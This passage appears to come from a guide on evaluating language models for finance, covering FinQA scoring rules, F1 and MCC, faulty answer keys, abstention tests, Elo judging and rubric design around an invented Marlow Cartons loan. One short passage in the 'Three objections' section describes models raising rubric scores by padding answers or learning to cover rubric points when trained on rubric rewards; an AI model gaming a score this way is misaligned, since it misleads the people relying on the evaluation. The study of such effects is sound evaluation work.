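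Marlow's coverage ratio shows both faults. The correct calculation is (40 − 4 − 11) ÷ 20 = 1.25. A model that uses last year's EBITDA and capital expenditure, and subtracts loan repayments instead of tax, gets (44 − 7 − 12) ÷ 20, which is also 1.25. Its answer is marked correct under execution accuracy but wrong under program accuracy. But a model that calculates EBITDA from operating profit, as 24 + 16, and gets everything else right also fails on program accuracy, because its inputs differ from the expert's.

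Two outside experts answered 200 of the FinQA questions and got 91.2% of results and 87.5% of steps right. Crowd workers without financial training got 50.7% of results right, and the best model of 2021 got 65.1%. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 84.4% without any solved examples (Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025, *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)*). In a November 2026 test, three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters scored 63% to 70%, and at best 73% after a procedure for repairing their answers (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *When Self-Verification Hurts*). FinQA can therefore still distinguish between small models. The strongest current models are probably close to the experts' 91%, and much of the remaining gap to 100% may come from disputes about the key.

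ConvFinQA (2022) turns this kind of question into a conversation, in which later questions make sense only with the earlier ones. A Marlow version might ask for this year's EBITDA, then "and last year?", then "so what was the change in percent?" FLaME tested 23 models on 20 datasets, including ConvFinQA. DeepSeek-R1 got 85.3% on it and GPT-4o 74.9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 40.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 28.0%, although both scored above 82% on FinQA. It is hard to believe that a model can do the calculation in a single question but fail most of the time in a conversation. Matlin and colleagues report that many replies were inconsistent in format, for example in rounding, so marking probably explains part of the gap. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

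### The same benchmark with two scores

Many people encounter FinQA as part of a larger suite. *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines 42 datasets covering 24 tasks, from tagging company names to credit scoring and share trading, and tests 21 models on them. It marks FinQA and ConvFinQA answers by exact match.

*MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a successor from an overlapping team, sorted datasets by difficulty using the average score of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It placed FinQA in the "hard" group, which means that the two models averaged below 20 out of 100. In FLaME, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 83.6% on FinQA and the slightly older Llama 3 70B scored 80.9%.

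Nothing about the models explains a difference of more than 60 points. Matlin and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answer from each reply, and they allowed a model to judge it. If Peng and colleagues kept FinBen's exact match, a reply such as "The margin was 12.41%" would score zero. The higher figure is probably more accurate, though it may be somewhat generous because the extracting and judging models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Two published FinQA scores may not be comparable if they were marked by different rules.

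### Labels

Some tasks allow only a few answers. In the Financial Phrase Bank, one of FinBen's datasets, the model must label a sentence as positive, negative or neutral for the company. Marking is easy because each label either matches the key or doesn't, but the percentage of correct labels can hide a serious weakness.

Suppose a model labels 100 sentences about borrowers, and its choices come out like this:

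| Correct label | Model chose negative | Model chose neutral | Model chose positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (10) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Neutral (60) | 1 | 55 | 4 |
| Positive (30) | 1 | 3 | 26 |

The model's accuracy is (4 + 55 + 26) ÷ 100 = 85%, but it missed six of the ten negative sentences, and a lender mostly wants to catch bad news. The F1 score for the negative label reflects these misses. Precision is the share of the model's "negative" choices that were correct, 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the truly negative sentences that it found, 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.50 for negative, 0.89 for neutral and 0.85 for positive.

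Two common ways to combine the three are macro F1, their plain average (0.75), and weighted F1, which counts each label by its number of sentences (0.84). Weighted F1 obscures the weakness almost as much as accuracy does. A model that always chose "neutral" would get 60% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.25. Papers that report only "F1" may mean either.

Peng and colleagues complain that seven of the eight text-classification datasets in the first version of FinBen, which had 36 datasets in all, were so easy that models scored above 60% without being shown examples. They have a point that easy datasets inflate averages, but a score above 60% doesn't prove that a dataset is easy, because a model that always answers "neutral" can score that high if enough of the labels are neutral.

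Fraud detection is more lopsided still. Suppose 10 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. So is a model that flags 12 payments and is right about 6 of them. Xie and colleagues score tasks like this with F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the payments that the model flagged correctly and wrongly, and TN and FN count those it passed correctly and wrongly. The second model scores (6 × 984 − 6 × 4) ÷ √(12 × 10 × 990 × 988) = 0.54. For the first model, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is scored as 0 by the usual convention.

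Models sometimes give a label that isn't on the list, as Matlin and colleagues saw in Banking77, a dataset with 77 types of customer request. The simplest rule is to count such replies as wrong and report how many there were. Scores drop sharply when the list is very long. On FNXL, where the model must tag figures in company filings from a very large set of accounting labels, the best F1 in FLaME was 0.057.

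### Facts and other answers in words

FinanceBench, which Islam and colleagues released in 2023, has 10,231 questions about public companies, each with a reference answer and supporting evidence from a filing. Some ask for a figure, such as a year's capital expenditure. Others ask for a judgment, such as whether a company is capital-intensive, and the reference answer is an analyst's conclusion. In the first evaluation, people marked answers to a sample of 150 questions by hand. GPT-4 Turbo with a document search system gave a wrong answer or none on 81% of them. That result is little evidence of how current models perform. The developers published only the 150-question sample, and on a test that small a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

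Marking by hand is slow, and simple automatic methods work badly on sentences. Xie and colleagues mark answers to 254 questions about European financial regulation partly by ROUGE, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference. But "the fund must report the trade" and "the fund need not report the trade" share most of their words and contradict each other. Answer matching is better suited to marking sentences, and the previous section gave evidence that it can agree with human markers.

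Suppose the question is what would let Marlow's bank demand early repayment, and the reference is "debt service coverage below 1.20". A matching model should accept "if DSCR drops under 1.2x". It should reject "if Marlow breaks its contract", which is true but doesn't answer the question, and "if coverage falls below 1.25". A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write the reference answer together with a note on what a reply must contain and what may vary.
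2. Have a program check the numbers, and leave only the wording to the matching model.
3. Give the matching model the question, the reference and the reply. Tell it to compare them without solving the question, and to answer "same", "different" or "unclear".
4. Leave out the name of the model that wrote the reply.
5. Have people mark a sample, including every "unclear" reply, and count the errors in each direction.

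*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a looser version. The benchmark has 660 questions on financial knowledge, 855 calculations and 60 tasks in which the model programs a trading strategy. Only some of the questions have options. For answers in words, the matching model is instructed to accept a reply if the meanings are "roughly consistent". That may be fine for a definition, but a lenient matcher could accept 12% when the correct answer is 12.4%.

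They compared the automatic marks with experts' marks on 300 replies. Agreement was above 95% on 200 closed items and 88.5% on 100 open ones, where most disputes were about whether two wordings meant the same thing. The open figures are slightly odd, because agreement on 100 yes-or-no marks would be a whole percentage. Also, 88.5% agreement on such marks allows a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of at most about 0.77, but the paper reports 0.81. Perhaps the experts used finer grades.

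How much 88.5% agreement affects a model's score depends on the direction of the matcher's errors. If the model answered 60 of 100 open questions correctly and the errors fall equally both ways, its score stays near 60%. If the matcher's only errors are marking wrong answers as correct, the score is about 71%.

When Kang and colleagues tested models in late 2025, GPT-5 got 55.0% of the calculations right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 43.1%, while four human experts averaged 89.1%. On knowledge, GPT-5 scored 83.9% and Claude 86.0%, much closer to the experts' 91.8%. Those models are now a year old, and the gap on calculations has probably narrowed. The key for the programming tasks is the simulated performance of an expert's strategy. When four experts wrote their own versions, their annual returns differed from the key by 1.5 percentage points on average, so smaller differences between models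 don't show which is better.

Some multiple-choice questions can't become short-answer questions because they make no sense without their list of options. A question about the "most appropriate" benchmark for a client's portfolio doesn't convert either, since the best of three options may not be the best in general. A yes-or-no question converts easily, but a guess is right half the time, so it is better to ask for the fact behind the answer. A question such as "Name a risk in this loan" has many good answers, so it needs a rubric.

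### When the key is wrong

Tang and colleagues rechecked 1,330 questions from four public sets of finance calculations. They corrected the answers to 95 questions and reworded another 113 that were ambiguous or unsolvable. One ambiguous question asked for "the range of" some values, which could mean the interval from 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

Tang and colleagues then compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the old and new versions. On CodeFinQA, a version of FinQA in which the model answers with a program, V3 rose from 61.8% to 85.4% and R1 from 60.9% to 87.4%, so R1 overtook V3. On FinanceMath, R1's lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. The corrections can't explain all of the gain on CodeFinQA, because they changed only 14% of the questions, which could add 14 points at most, and Tang and colleagues marked the new version more strictly. The rest probably came from spelling out the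 units, signs and format of the answer, which models had sometimes had to guess in the old version.

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* reviewed 100 FinQA errors and traced 7 to the key or the question. As models improve and make fewer real mistakes, faulty keys account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

Repairing a question can create a new ambiguity. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test on long documents, changed 106 of 1,082 entries. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but the filing listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately. The editors first changed the question to cover all debt plus all leases. They then found that a note in the filing mentioned another $41 million of short-term borrowings, which "all debt" would include. The final wording names the lines on the balance sheet. Each correction comes with the old entry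 and the evidence for the change, so readers can check the reasoning.

Finding such problems before release saves work. *FinMMDocR* (2025) started with 759 candidate questions about financial documents and discarded 159. Of the remaining 600, 494 needed changes. Most of the changes were to the record of where each figure came from, but 80 were to the code that calculated the answer.

When a program generates the questions, one bad formula spoils every question made from it, as happened in Ran and colleagues' atmospheric science problems. Reviewers for *FinChain* (2025) therefore check each template's formula, arithmetic, units and rounding for errors such as using simple interest where the question needs compound interest.

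A tester with little time can first check the questions where several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. This search only finds errors that lower the models' scores. It misses mistakes that the models share with the key's author, so the tester should also check a random sample.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Even with a perfect key, marking checks only the final answer. Guo, Liang and colleagues show a reply that quotes two real figures from a filing but puts each under the other's heading. Checking that both numbers appear in the document would miss the swap. If a question asked only for their sum, the reply would still be correct.

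Marking the source as well as the answer partly closes this gap. FinRank, a 2026 benchmark on company filings, counts an answer as right only if the model also cites at least one passage that supports it. Under that rule, the three open models that scored 63% to 70% on FinQA scored 24% to 31%, though the questions are also different, so the rule explains only part of the drop. In FinReasoning (2026), a Chinese benchmark on research reports, experts check which database fields, dates and companies went into a calculation, so that a model can't pass by reaching the right number from the wrong data. This takes more work than comparing two numbers, but a test of calculation for a bank should probably include this check for at least a sample of answers.

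Marking against a key also requires questions that can be answered as asked. If a banker asks for Marlow's coverage ratio but forgets to include the tax bill, the model should ask for the missing figure. If it treats tax as zero without saying so, the loan looks safer than it is. Ordinary short-answer benchmarks contain almost no questions like this, because every item needs an answer in the key.

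Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026), in *VerifiQuant*, built a set that does contain them. GPT-5.2 drafted 80 finance queries, and five people with financial training decided how an assistant should respond to each. They agreed closely, with a κ of 0.84. They judged that 34 queries deserved a number. For 20 the assistant should ask for missing information, for 10 it should ask what the user meant, and 16 were outside the task, such as requests for advice or a forecast. Ko and colleagues ran four systems, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

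| System | Gave a number on the 46 queries that shouldn't get one | Answered, of the 34 that should | Correct, of those 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons and calculates by itself | 10 | 34 | 33 |
| The model gets four formula descriptions and writes a program | 26 | 34 | 34 |
| The same, with instructions to check the query first | 6 | 22 | 22 |
| VerifiQuant, which checks the query in stages against a library of formulas | 4 | 7 | 6 |

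A normal benchmark would contain only the 34 answerable queries, and the program-writing system would rank first with 100%. That system also gave a number on more than half of the queries where the experts wanted something else.

VerifiQuant's own figure is less impressive than it looks. Most of its refusals happened because it found no suitable formula in its library, which was built from a random sample of 250 questions. It also refused 27 of the 34 good queries, and the difference between 4 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The instructions to check first look like the better choice for most banks, though they too left 12 answerable queries unanswered.

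In a separate set of altered questions, Ko and colleagues changed a share's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165. The program-writing systems reported a weekly gain of 6,500%. The arithmetic is correct, so the answer would get full marks against a key calculated from the altered figures.

In the first drafts, the queries meant to lack one input had no figures at all, which made them easy to spot. Ko and colleagues rewrote them so that each gave several figures and omitted exactly one that the calculation needed. Two items in the set of altered questions were faulty because they removed the number of shares, which has a standard default of 100, so answering them was reasonable.

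A bank could add 50 such queries to a test of 200 ordinary questions and report the false-answer and false-abstention rates from the previous section. It should keep these rates separate from the main score, because a model that declines every question would get all 50 right.

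## Writing a rubric for open-ended finance answers

Two sound memos may make different recommendations about Marlow's new loan, so a marker has to judge each one. The marker can pick the better of two memos, compare a memo with one that an expert wrote, or check it against a rubric. The marker in finance benchmarks is usually a language model, which makes mistakes, but the three methods would measure different things even if the marker were perfect.

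### Choosing the better of two answers

Picking a winner is the easiest method to set up, since nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. Yang and colleagues, who objected to tests with fixed answers, used this method in UCFE. They first surveyed 804 people, about 63% of them from China and 36% from the United States, on which financial tasks they did and where they got their information. They then built 330 items of 17 types. Four types are single requests, such as summarising a news story or calculating a ratio. The other 13 are conversations, in which the model might draft part of a valuation report, assess a borrower or look for signs of insider trading.

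GPT-4o plays the client in these conversations. It gets background facts and a goal, and it keeps asking until the tested model has met the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compares two models' conversations about the same item and judges the result a win, a loss or a tie.

Yang and colleagues turn these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each model starts at 1,000 points, and every match moves points from one model to the other. The number of points depends on how surprising the result is. If a model has rating R and its opponent has rating Ro, the model's expected score is

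E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Ro − R)/400))

and its new rating is R + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. UCFE sets K at 4.

Suppose model A, rated 1,100, and model B, rated 1,000, both write a memo about Marlow. A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. If A wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points and B loses the same. If B wins, A falls by 2.56 points to 1,097.44 and B rises to 1,002.56. A tie lowers A's rating by 0.56 points, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is less than A's expected score.

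Tongyi-Finance-14B had the highest rating of UCFE's 11 models, 1,157, and Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest, 814. Under the rating formula, Tongyi-Finance-14B has an expected score of about 0.88 against Qwen2.5-7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The ratings also don't show whether a bank could use any of the answers, because they only compare the models with each other. One model would still have finished top if all 11 had left the new loan out of Marlow's coverage ratio.

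The order of the matches also affects the ratings. With K at 4, half of a match's effect on a rating disappears after about 120 more matches against similar opponents, and each UCFE model played thousands. The last matches therefore count most, unless the tester shuffles them. Match order and ties may each help explain why CFGPT2-7B finished a point behind Tongyi-Finance-14B although it won 3,972 matches to Tongyi's 3,614.

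To check the ratings against human preference, Yang and colleagues asked 15 finance professionals and students to review ten verdicts each. They recalculated the ratings from the reviewed verdicts, and the new ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.78. The 95% range is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.94, if each of the 11 models counts as one data point. A bigger problem is that the reviewers started from the existing verdicts and chose again only if a verdict directly contradicted their expertise. People tend to let a plausible verdict stand, so this probably raised the correlation. Showing the reviewers the two conversations without a verdict would have been better.

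The ratings would not measure correctness even if they matched human preference perfectly. UCFE includes a task on calculating financial indicators, where each question has a right answer. GPT-4o came last of the 11 models on this task, and the small CFGPT2-7B came first, but GPT-4o is unlikely to have been the worst of them at arithmetic. The judge received the right answers as hints, but if both models calculated correctly, it could only call a tie or choose on other grounds. Llama-3.1-70B also finished about 135 points below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger model's wordiness.

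Picking the preferred answer is probably the best of the three methods for judging qualities like clarity and tact, because people can often recognise a clear and tactful reply to a worried client without being able to list what makes it so.

### Comparing with a model answer

An expert's reference answer gives the marker a fixed standard. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) contains 565 questions about the filings of 29 companies, with reference answers by three finance experts. One question asks how NVIDIA's interest coverage changed from 2023 to 2024. The reference answer gives the formula, the figures and the results, 16.1 and 128.3. GPT-4o compares each reply with the reference answer five times, each time giving it 2 for correct, 1 for partly correct or 0 for incorrect. Fixed cut-offs then turn the total into a final mark.

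This is close to answer matching, with a longer reference and a mark between right and wrong. It suits SECQUE because the experts had to write questions with objective answers in the supplied pages. GPT-4o scored best of the seven 2024 models tested, with 69% of its answers fully correct. Nearly all the models did worst on the 72 "analyst insights" questions, which require drawing a conclusion from several pieces of data. Ben Yoash and colleagues say the marking may also be less reliable on these questions, so the low scores may not be due entirely to the models.

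The middle mark carries little information. A reply could get a 1 for two correct ratios and a wrong conclusion, or for a good conclusion and one wrong ratio. Experts who marked a sample of replies by hand did not always agree on when to give a 1. Ben Yoash and colleagues recorded a 2 when the experts split between 1 and 2, and a 0 when they split between 0 and 1.

The method fails on the Marlow loan. If the model answer recommends refusing the loan, a memo that recommends lending half now and half against signed orders differs from it on the most visible point, though the memo may be just as sound. A tester could write several model answers, but they would probably never cover every good memo. It is easier to list what all good memos have in common, as a rubric does.

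### Turning expert judgement into criteria

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published rules for writing a finance rubric. The benchmark has 928 research tasks, mostly about listed companies, written by 52 finance professionals, most of them current or former investment bankers and private equity investors.

**Drafting.** An expert first writes a full answer, then lists the steps that any perfect answer must contain. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues told their experts to include a step only if 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belonged there. Analysts can derive a company's revenue over the last twelve months in several ways, so a criterion that requires one of them would mark down sound answers. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and nobody polled 100 experts. For Marlow, this rule would keep the coverage ratio after the new loan and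 probably drop the extra EBITDA needed to restore it, which many good lenders would leave out.

Each criterion should be a yes-or-no question about one thing and include the exact value and date. For example, "Identifies the share count from the latest filing" should instead state the number of shares and the quarter, so that the marker doesn't have to look up the filing. The marker must also be able to apply each criterion without reading the others, so a criterion can't refer to "the above calculation".

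These rules have a cost, which one of the benchmark's own tasks shows. Udemy sells online courses to companies. The task asks how much its recurring revenue from business customers would grow in a year if existing customers kept paying at the rate of its large customers, 97%, and new customers added $25 million. The starting figure is $527.20 million, so the answer is (527.20 × 0.97 + 25) ÷ 527.20 − 1 = 1.74%. The rubric has nine criteria:

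| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting revenue is $527.20 million | 1 |
| Large customers' rate is 97% | 3 |
| Multiplies the two to get retained revenue | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 |
| Adds this to retained revenue | 2 |
| Next year's revenue is $536.38 million | 5 |
| Growth is $9.18 million | 1 |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 |

The points in the table add up to 30, although Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues give the total as 32. A model that misreads 97% as 95% and does everything else properly loses 24 of the 30 points, because every later value is also wrong. A human examiner would normally deduct points for the misreading but not for the errors that follow from it. The two criteria about method reduce the loss a little, and a tester who wants more lenient scoring can give them more weight.

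**Weighting.** BigFinanceBench allows 1 to 10 points per criterion and always gives the final answer a meaningful share. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025), which covers finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, uses four levels: additional, minor, major and critical, worth 1 to 4 points. Its experts also had to write down why each criterion mattered, which is useful because it is hard to justify giving four points to a small detail.

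**Conditions that void an answer.** When a rubric adds up points, an answer with a fatal mistake can still earn a decent score from minor items. One remedy is a condition that sets the whole mark to zero. UCFE gives its judge such conditions for each item. For example, a section of a valuation report must give the date the parties signed the agreement, or the judge must mark it incorrect. Other conditions list things the answer should avoid, such as vague language. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses the milder remedy of criteria with negative points.

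Experts' first drafts of a rubric usually need testing and revision. For *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation* (FIRE), Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had annotators apply each draft to sample answers from models. They looked for answers the rubric could not score, ambiguous wording, and marks that differed between annotators, and they revised the rubric until these problems were gone. ProfBench's reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement. In BigFinanceBench, a second expert redid every calculation, and the logs contain substantive comments or edits on 748 of the 928 tasks.

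### Marking two memos about Marlow

Here are two invented memos on the loan. The first is fluent:

> Marlow Cartons wants to borrow $20 million over five years at 8% to meet growing demand. EBITDA slipped from $44 million to $40 million, but debt service coverage remains sound at 1.25, comfortably above the contractual minimum of 1.20. The new line will strengthen the company's market position. We recommend approving the loan, secured on the new machines. Management should also tell us which customers will buy the additional output.

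The second is terse:

> I would decline the loan for now. With it, payments due would be $25.6 million, and current earnings would cover them 0.99 times, below the 1.20 minimum. I would reconsider if Marlow brings signed orders for the extra cartons.

A rubric of eight criteria separates them:

| Criterion | Points | Fluent memo | Terse memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the amount, length and interest rate of the loan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
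| Puts the first year's payments at $25.6 million | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Puts coverage with the new loan at 0.97 to 1.00 on current earnings | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Points out that this is below the 1.20 minimum | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends refusal, or a loan with conditions that deal with the shortfall | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Notes that EBITDA fell from $44 million to $40 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks for evidence that customers will buy the extra cartons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
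| Names some protection for the bank, such as security | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **5** | **17** |

The third criterion accepts a range because a lender who ignores the small tax saving on the new interest gets 0.98, which is close enough for this decision. The fifth criterion leaves room for judgement, so a memo that proposed a staged loan could also earn all four points.

Most of the gap between the two memos' scores comes from the weights. If every criterion counted equally, the fluent memo would get four out of eight and the terse one five. One more criterion about clear presentation could then tie them, even though the fluent memo would lose the bank money and the terse one would not.

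The bank might also add a voiding condition, since the fluent memo's coverage ratio of 1.25 leaves out payments on the loan it recommends. A first draft could be "scores zero if it gives coverage as 1.25". A trial on sample answers would show that this also voids good memos, which may well mention this year's 1.25 before showing how the new loan changes it. A safer wording, which still gives the fluent memo zero, is "scores zero if it recommends lending based on a coverage ratio that leaves out payments on the new loan". Because a voiding condition can remove all of an answer's points at once, a person should confirm each case in which the judge applies it.

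Some lenders would find 17 out of 20 generous for a three-sentence memo that never discusses why earnings fell. If the loan committee needs a full document, the rubric should include criteria for one, and the memo would then score lower.

The other two methods could easily go wrong on this pair. A judge who doesn't recalculate the coverage ratio might well prefer the fluent memo. Grading against a model answer that recommends refusal would favour the terse memo, but it would also count against the staged loan.

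### How the finance benchmarks compare

| | SECQUE | FIRE | ProfBench | BigFinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | 565 | 2,000 | 80, of which 20 are finance | 928 |
| What the marker uses | One model answer | A separate 1-to-5 scale for each question | 15 to 60 weighted criteria per task | 15,656 weighted criteria, about 17 per task |
| Who writes it | Experts | Models draft, experts revise | Experts, who may not use models | Experts, with a second expert as reviewer |
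| Highest score reported | GPT-4o, 69% | XuanYuan 4.0, 79% | GPT-5, 64% on finance | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 59% |

PRBench, which Akyürek and colleagues released in 2025, also has expert-written criteria for finance and law. Unlike BigFinanceBench, it doesn't run models as agents or mark each step of the working, according to Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues.

None of the four top scores measures the share of real financial work a model can do. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues kept a task only if their own research agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had failed it, so the 59% is a score on hard tasks. It also dates from June 2026. Rogo, the company behind the benchmark, has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol got 53% of final answers right, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 in the original study. The strongest models of December 2026 probably do better still.

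Another reason for caution about FIRE's 79% is that it pools the 2,000 open-ended questions with 1,000 that have fixed answers. The winning model, XuanYuan 4.0, comes from Du Xiaoman, which also led the work on the benchmark and trained the model that marks the open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 was less than two points behind. ProfBench's published scores use only the public half of the tasks, which contains ten on finance, too few to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

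BigFinanceBench shows what a rubric adds, because its judges mark both the working and the final answer. All ten models scored higher on the rubric than on final answers, by 16 points on average. The two rankings mostly agreed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 9 points on final answers and lost to it by 2 on the rubric. Rogo says this is because Pro often gives confident answers without completing the underlying process. But the judges can credit only the steps a model shows, so Pro may also have lost points for steps it did without showing them. Skipped steps and unshown steps would both be a problem for a bank that has to audit its analysts' work.

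The rubric also shows where a model goes wrong. Nine of the ten models usually earned 84% to 88% of the calculation points when they had found every figure and definition correctly. The models differed much more in how often they found them all. A bank could respond by giving a model better access to filings, but a pairwise rating or a mark of 1 out of 2 wouldn't show that this was the step to improve.

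### Letting a model draft the rubric

Expert rubrics take a lot of time to write and keep current. ProfBench's experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and a rubric that relies on a company's figures goes out of date when the company reports new ones. FIRE saves some of the writing time by having several models propose criteria and another model merge them before an expert revises the draft.

In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts write general guidance once, on matters such as what counts as evidence and how to divide points, and models apply it to each new question. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, researches the question and must support every value expected in the answer with a cited source or a calculation it has run. A reviewer model from another company, Claude Opus 5, rechecks the sources and recalculates the values. A program then enforces rules, for example that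 the points add up to 100 and that more than half of them go to what the question asks for. If the models can't satisfy the rules, a person steps in.

One question about the retailer QVC asked for two debt ratios. The draft rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to the earnings figure used in both. After review, each ratio was worth 30 points and the earnings figure 15.

Lee and colleagues compared their rubrics with expert ones on three benchmarks and eight models:

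| | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria that the generated rubric also contains, with the same value | 61% | 41% | 81% |
| The same, for a rubric from a single prompt | 33% | 33% | 46% |
| Agreement on the ranking of answers (1 = same order, 0 = no relation) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Average difference between the two scores, in points | 19 | 22 | 19 |

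Leaving ties aside, an agreement of 0.62 means that the two rubrics put about four in five pairs of answers in the same order, which is useful for choosing between models. A difference of 19 points makes it very hard to use the generated rubric with a pass mark, because an answer that scores 70% on the experts' rubric could easily score 50% on the generated one.

Each criterion needs to include the expected value as well as the topic. When a match only required the same topic, two simpler methods covered more of the expert criteria than FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks. Yet one of them, Qworld, agreed least with the experts' ranking of answers on every benchmark. A model can easily write the criterion "States the coverage ratio", but the fluent Marlow memo would meet it. The reviews are also essential. Without them, the share of matching criteria on BigFinanceBench fell from 61% to 42%,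 and the average difference in scores rose from 19 points to nearly 29.

Three analysts then compared expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The analysts were in-house, so they may share the tastes of the people who wrote the guidance. Still, the result suggests that a model's rubric can be a good first draft. For the Marlow loan, it would make sense for a model to propose the criteria and work out the figures, and for two lenders to decide on the weights and the voiding conditions.

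### Three objections

**A rubric gives points only for what it lists.** An analyst who noticed that Marlow's largest customer was about to close would deserve credit, but the rubric above has no points for that, and no penalty for a false statement that nobody foresaw. A model can raise its score by mentioning as much as possible, since each extra remark might match a criterion. The effect of length seems modest so far. When Wang, Jung and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more, its answers grew by 32% and its ProfBench score rose by 1.1 points. When they set it to write less, its answers shrank by 31% and its score fell by 3 points.

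The danger is greater if developers train on rubrics, as some researchers already do by using the rubric score as the model's reward. The model then learns to cover the kinds of points that rubrics contain. Only 50 of BigFinanceBench's 928 tasks are public, which helps against this. A tester can also ask an expert to review a sample of the highest-scoring answers. If the expert often finds them unacceptable, the rubric is missing something.

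**Experts disagree about which criteria a rubric should include.** They agree very well about whether an answer meets a given criterion. In ProfBench, three experts in the same field judged 1,127 such cases with a κ of 0.91. Such high agreement is expected with narrow yes-or-no criteria, and it doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones. Of the analysts who reviewed Lee and colleagues' rubrics, two tended to object when a rubric gave points for intermediate steps, and the third objected when it didn't.

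BigFinanceBench avoids the problem by leaving out opinion questions. This makes its marks more dependable but excludes the Marlow loan and much of what senior bankers do. FinAutoRubric instead accepts any well-supported conclusion on such questions and gives separate points for the conclusion, the evidence and the reasoning. On Lee and colleagues' own set of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra came first with 77% overall, scoring 87% on the judgement criteria and 69% on criteria about non-numerical facts. The gap may mean that models are better at judgement than at finding facts, but a criterion that accepts many answers is also easier to satisfy.

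**Detailed criteria turn an open task back into a checklist.** This is largely true of the benchmarks above. The Udemy task ends in a single number, 1.74%, which a program could check against a key. Only the route to that number is open, because the model has to find the figures and decide how to combine them. FrontierFinance's answers are long, but most of its criteria also check plain facts.

A checklist is still the right tool for much of a credit memo, because separate criteria let the tester see a wrong coverage ratio however well the memo reads. But if a tester drops criteria because they are hard to check, the rubric can end up covering twelve facts and not the recommendation. FIRE's 1-to-5 scales keep more of the overall judgement, but markers find them harder to apply consistently. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to report one score for the facts and calculations and another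 for the recommendation and its reasons, with lenders marking a larger sample for the second.

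## Checking a language model that marks the answers

Someone still has to apply a rubric to every answer, and a benchmark produces a great many. *BizFinBench* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 6,781 questions in Chinese, mostly from users of an investment app. Three of its nine task types, with 3,092 questions in total, need judgement to mark. That makes about 77,000 answers across the 25 models, and an expert who spent five minutes on each would need more than three years of full-time work. GPT-4o marked them instead. The whole evaluation, including running the 25 models, took about ten hours and cost $21,000.

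Other finance benchmarks also use a language model to mark answers. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants for company finance departments, GPT-5.2 scores each answer against a list of statements about what a good answer contains. Stanishevskii and colleagues call marking by a model a scalable compromise. Payzun and colleagues want banks to treat a model's scores as diagnostic evidence and regularly check them against human ratings.

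### Marking a sample blind

To check a judge, the tester takes a sample of answers from every model and every type of question, and at least two experts mark each answer with the judge's rubric. The experts should not see the judge's marks or know which model wrote the answer. In *FinReasoning*, the experts saw the judge's scores and explanations and decided whether they were valid. As in UCFE's check, this probably makes the experts' agreement with the judge look too high.

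In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hid the judge's scores and the models' names from their reviewer, and fixed the judge's prompt before the check began. A tester who instead adjusts the prompt until the judge matches the experts needs a new set of expert marks to find out how good the judge is. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, combines three judges using weights chosen to match the human marks as closely as possible, so its agreement figures of 89% to 90% are probably a little too high.

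*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a routine that Meta uses for customer-service agents. The judge and a reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons, then decides. This saves expert time but misses cases where the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake.

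### How 90% agreement can hide a poor judge

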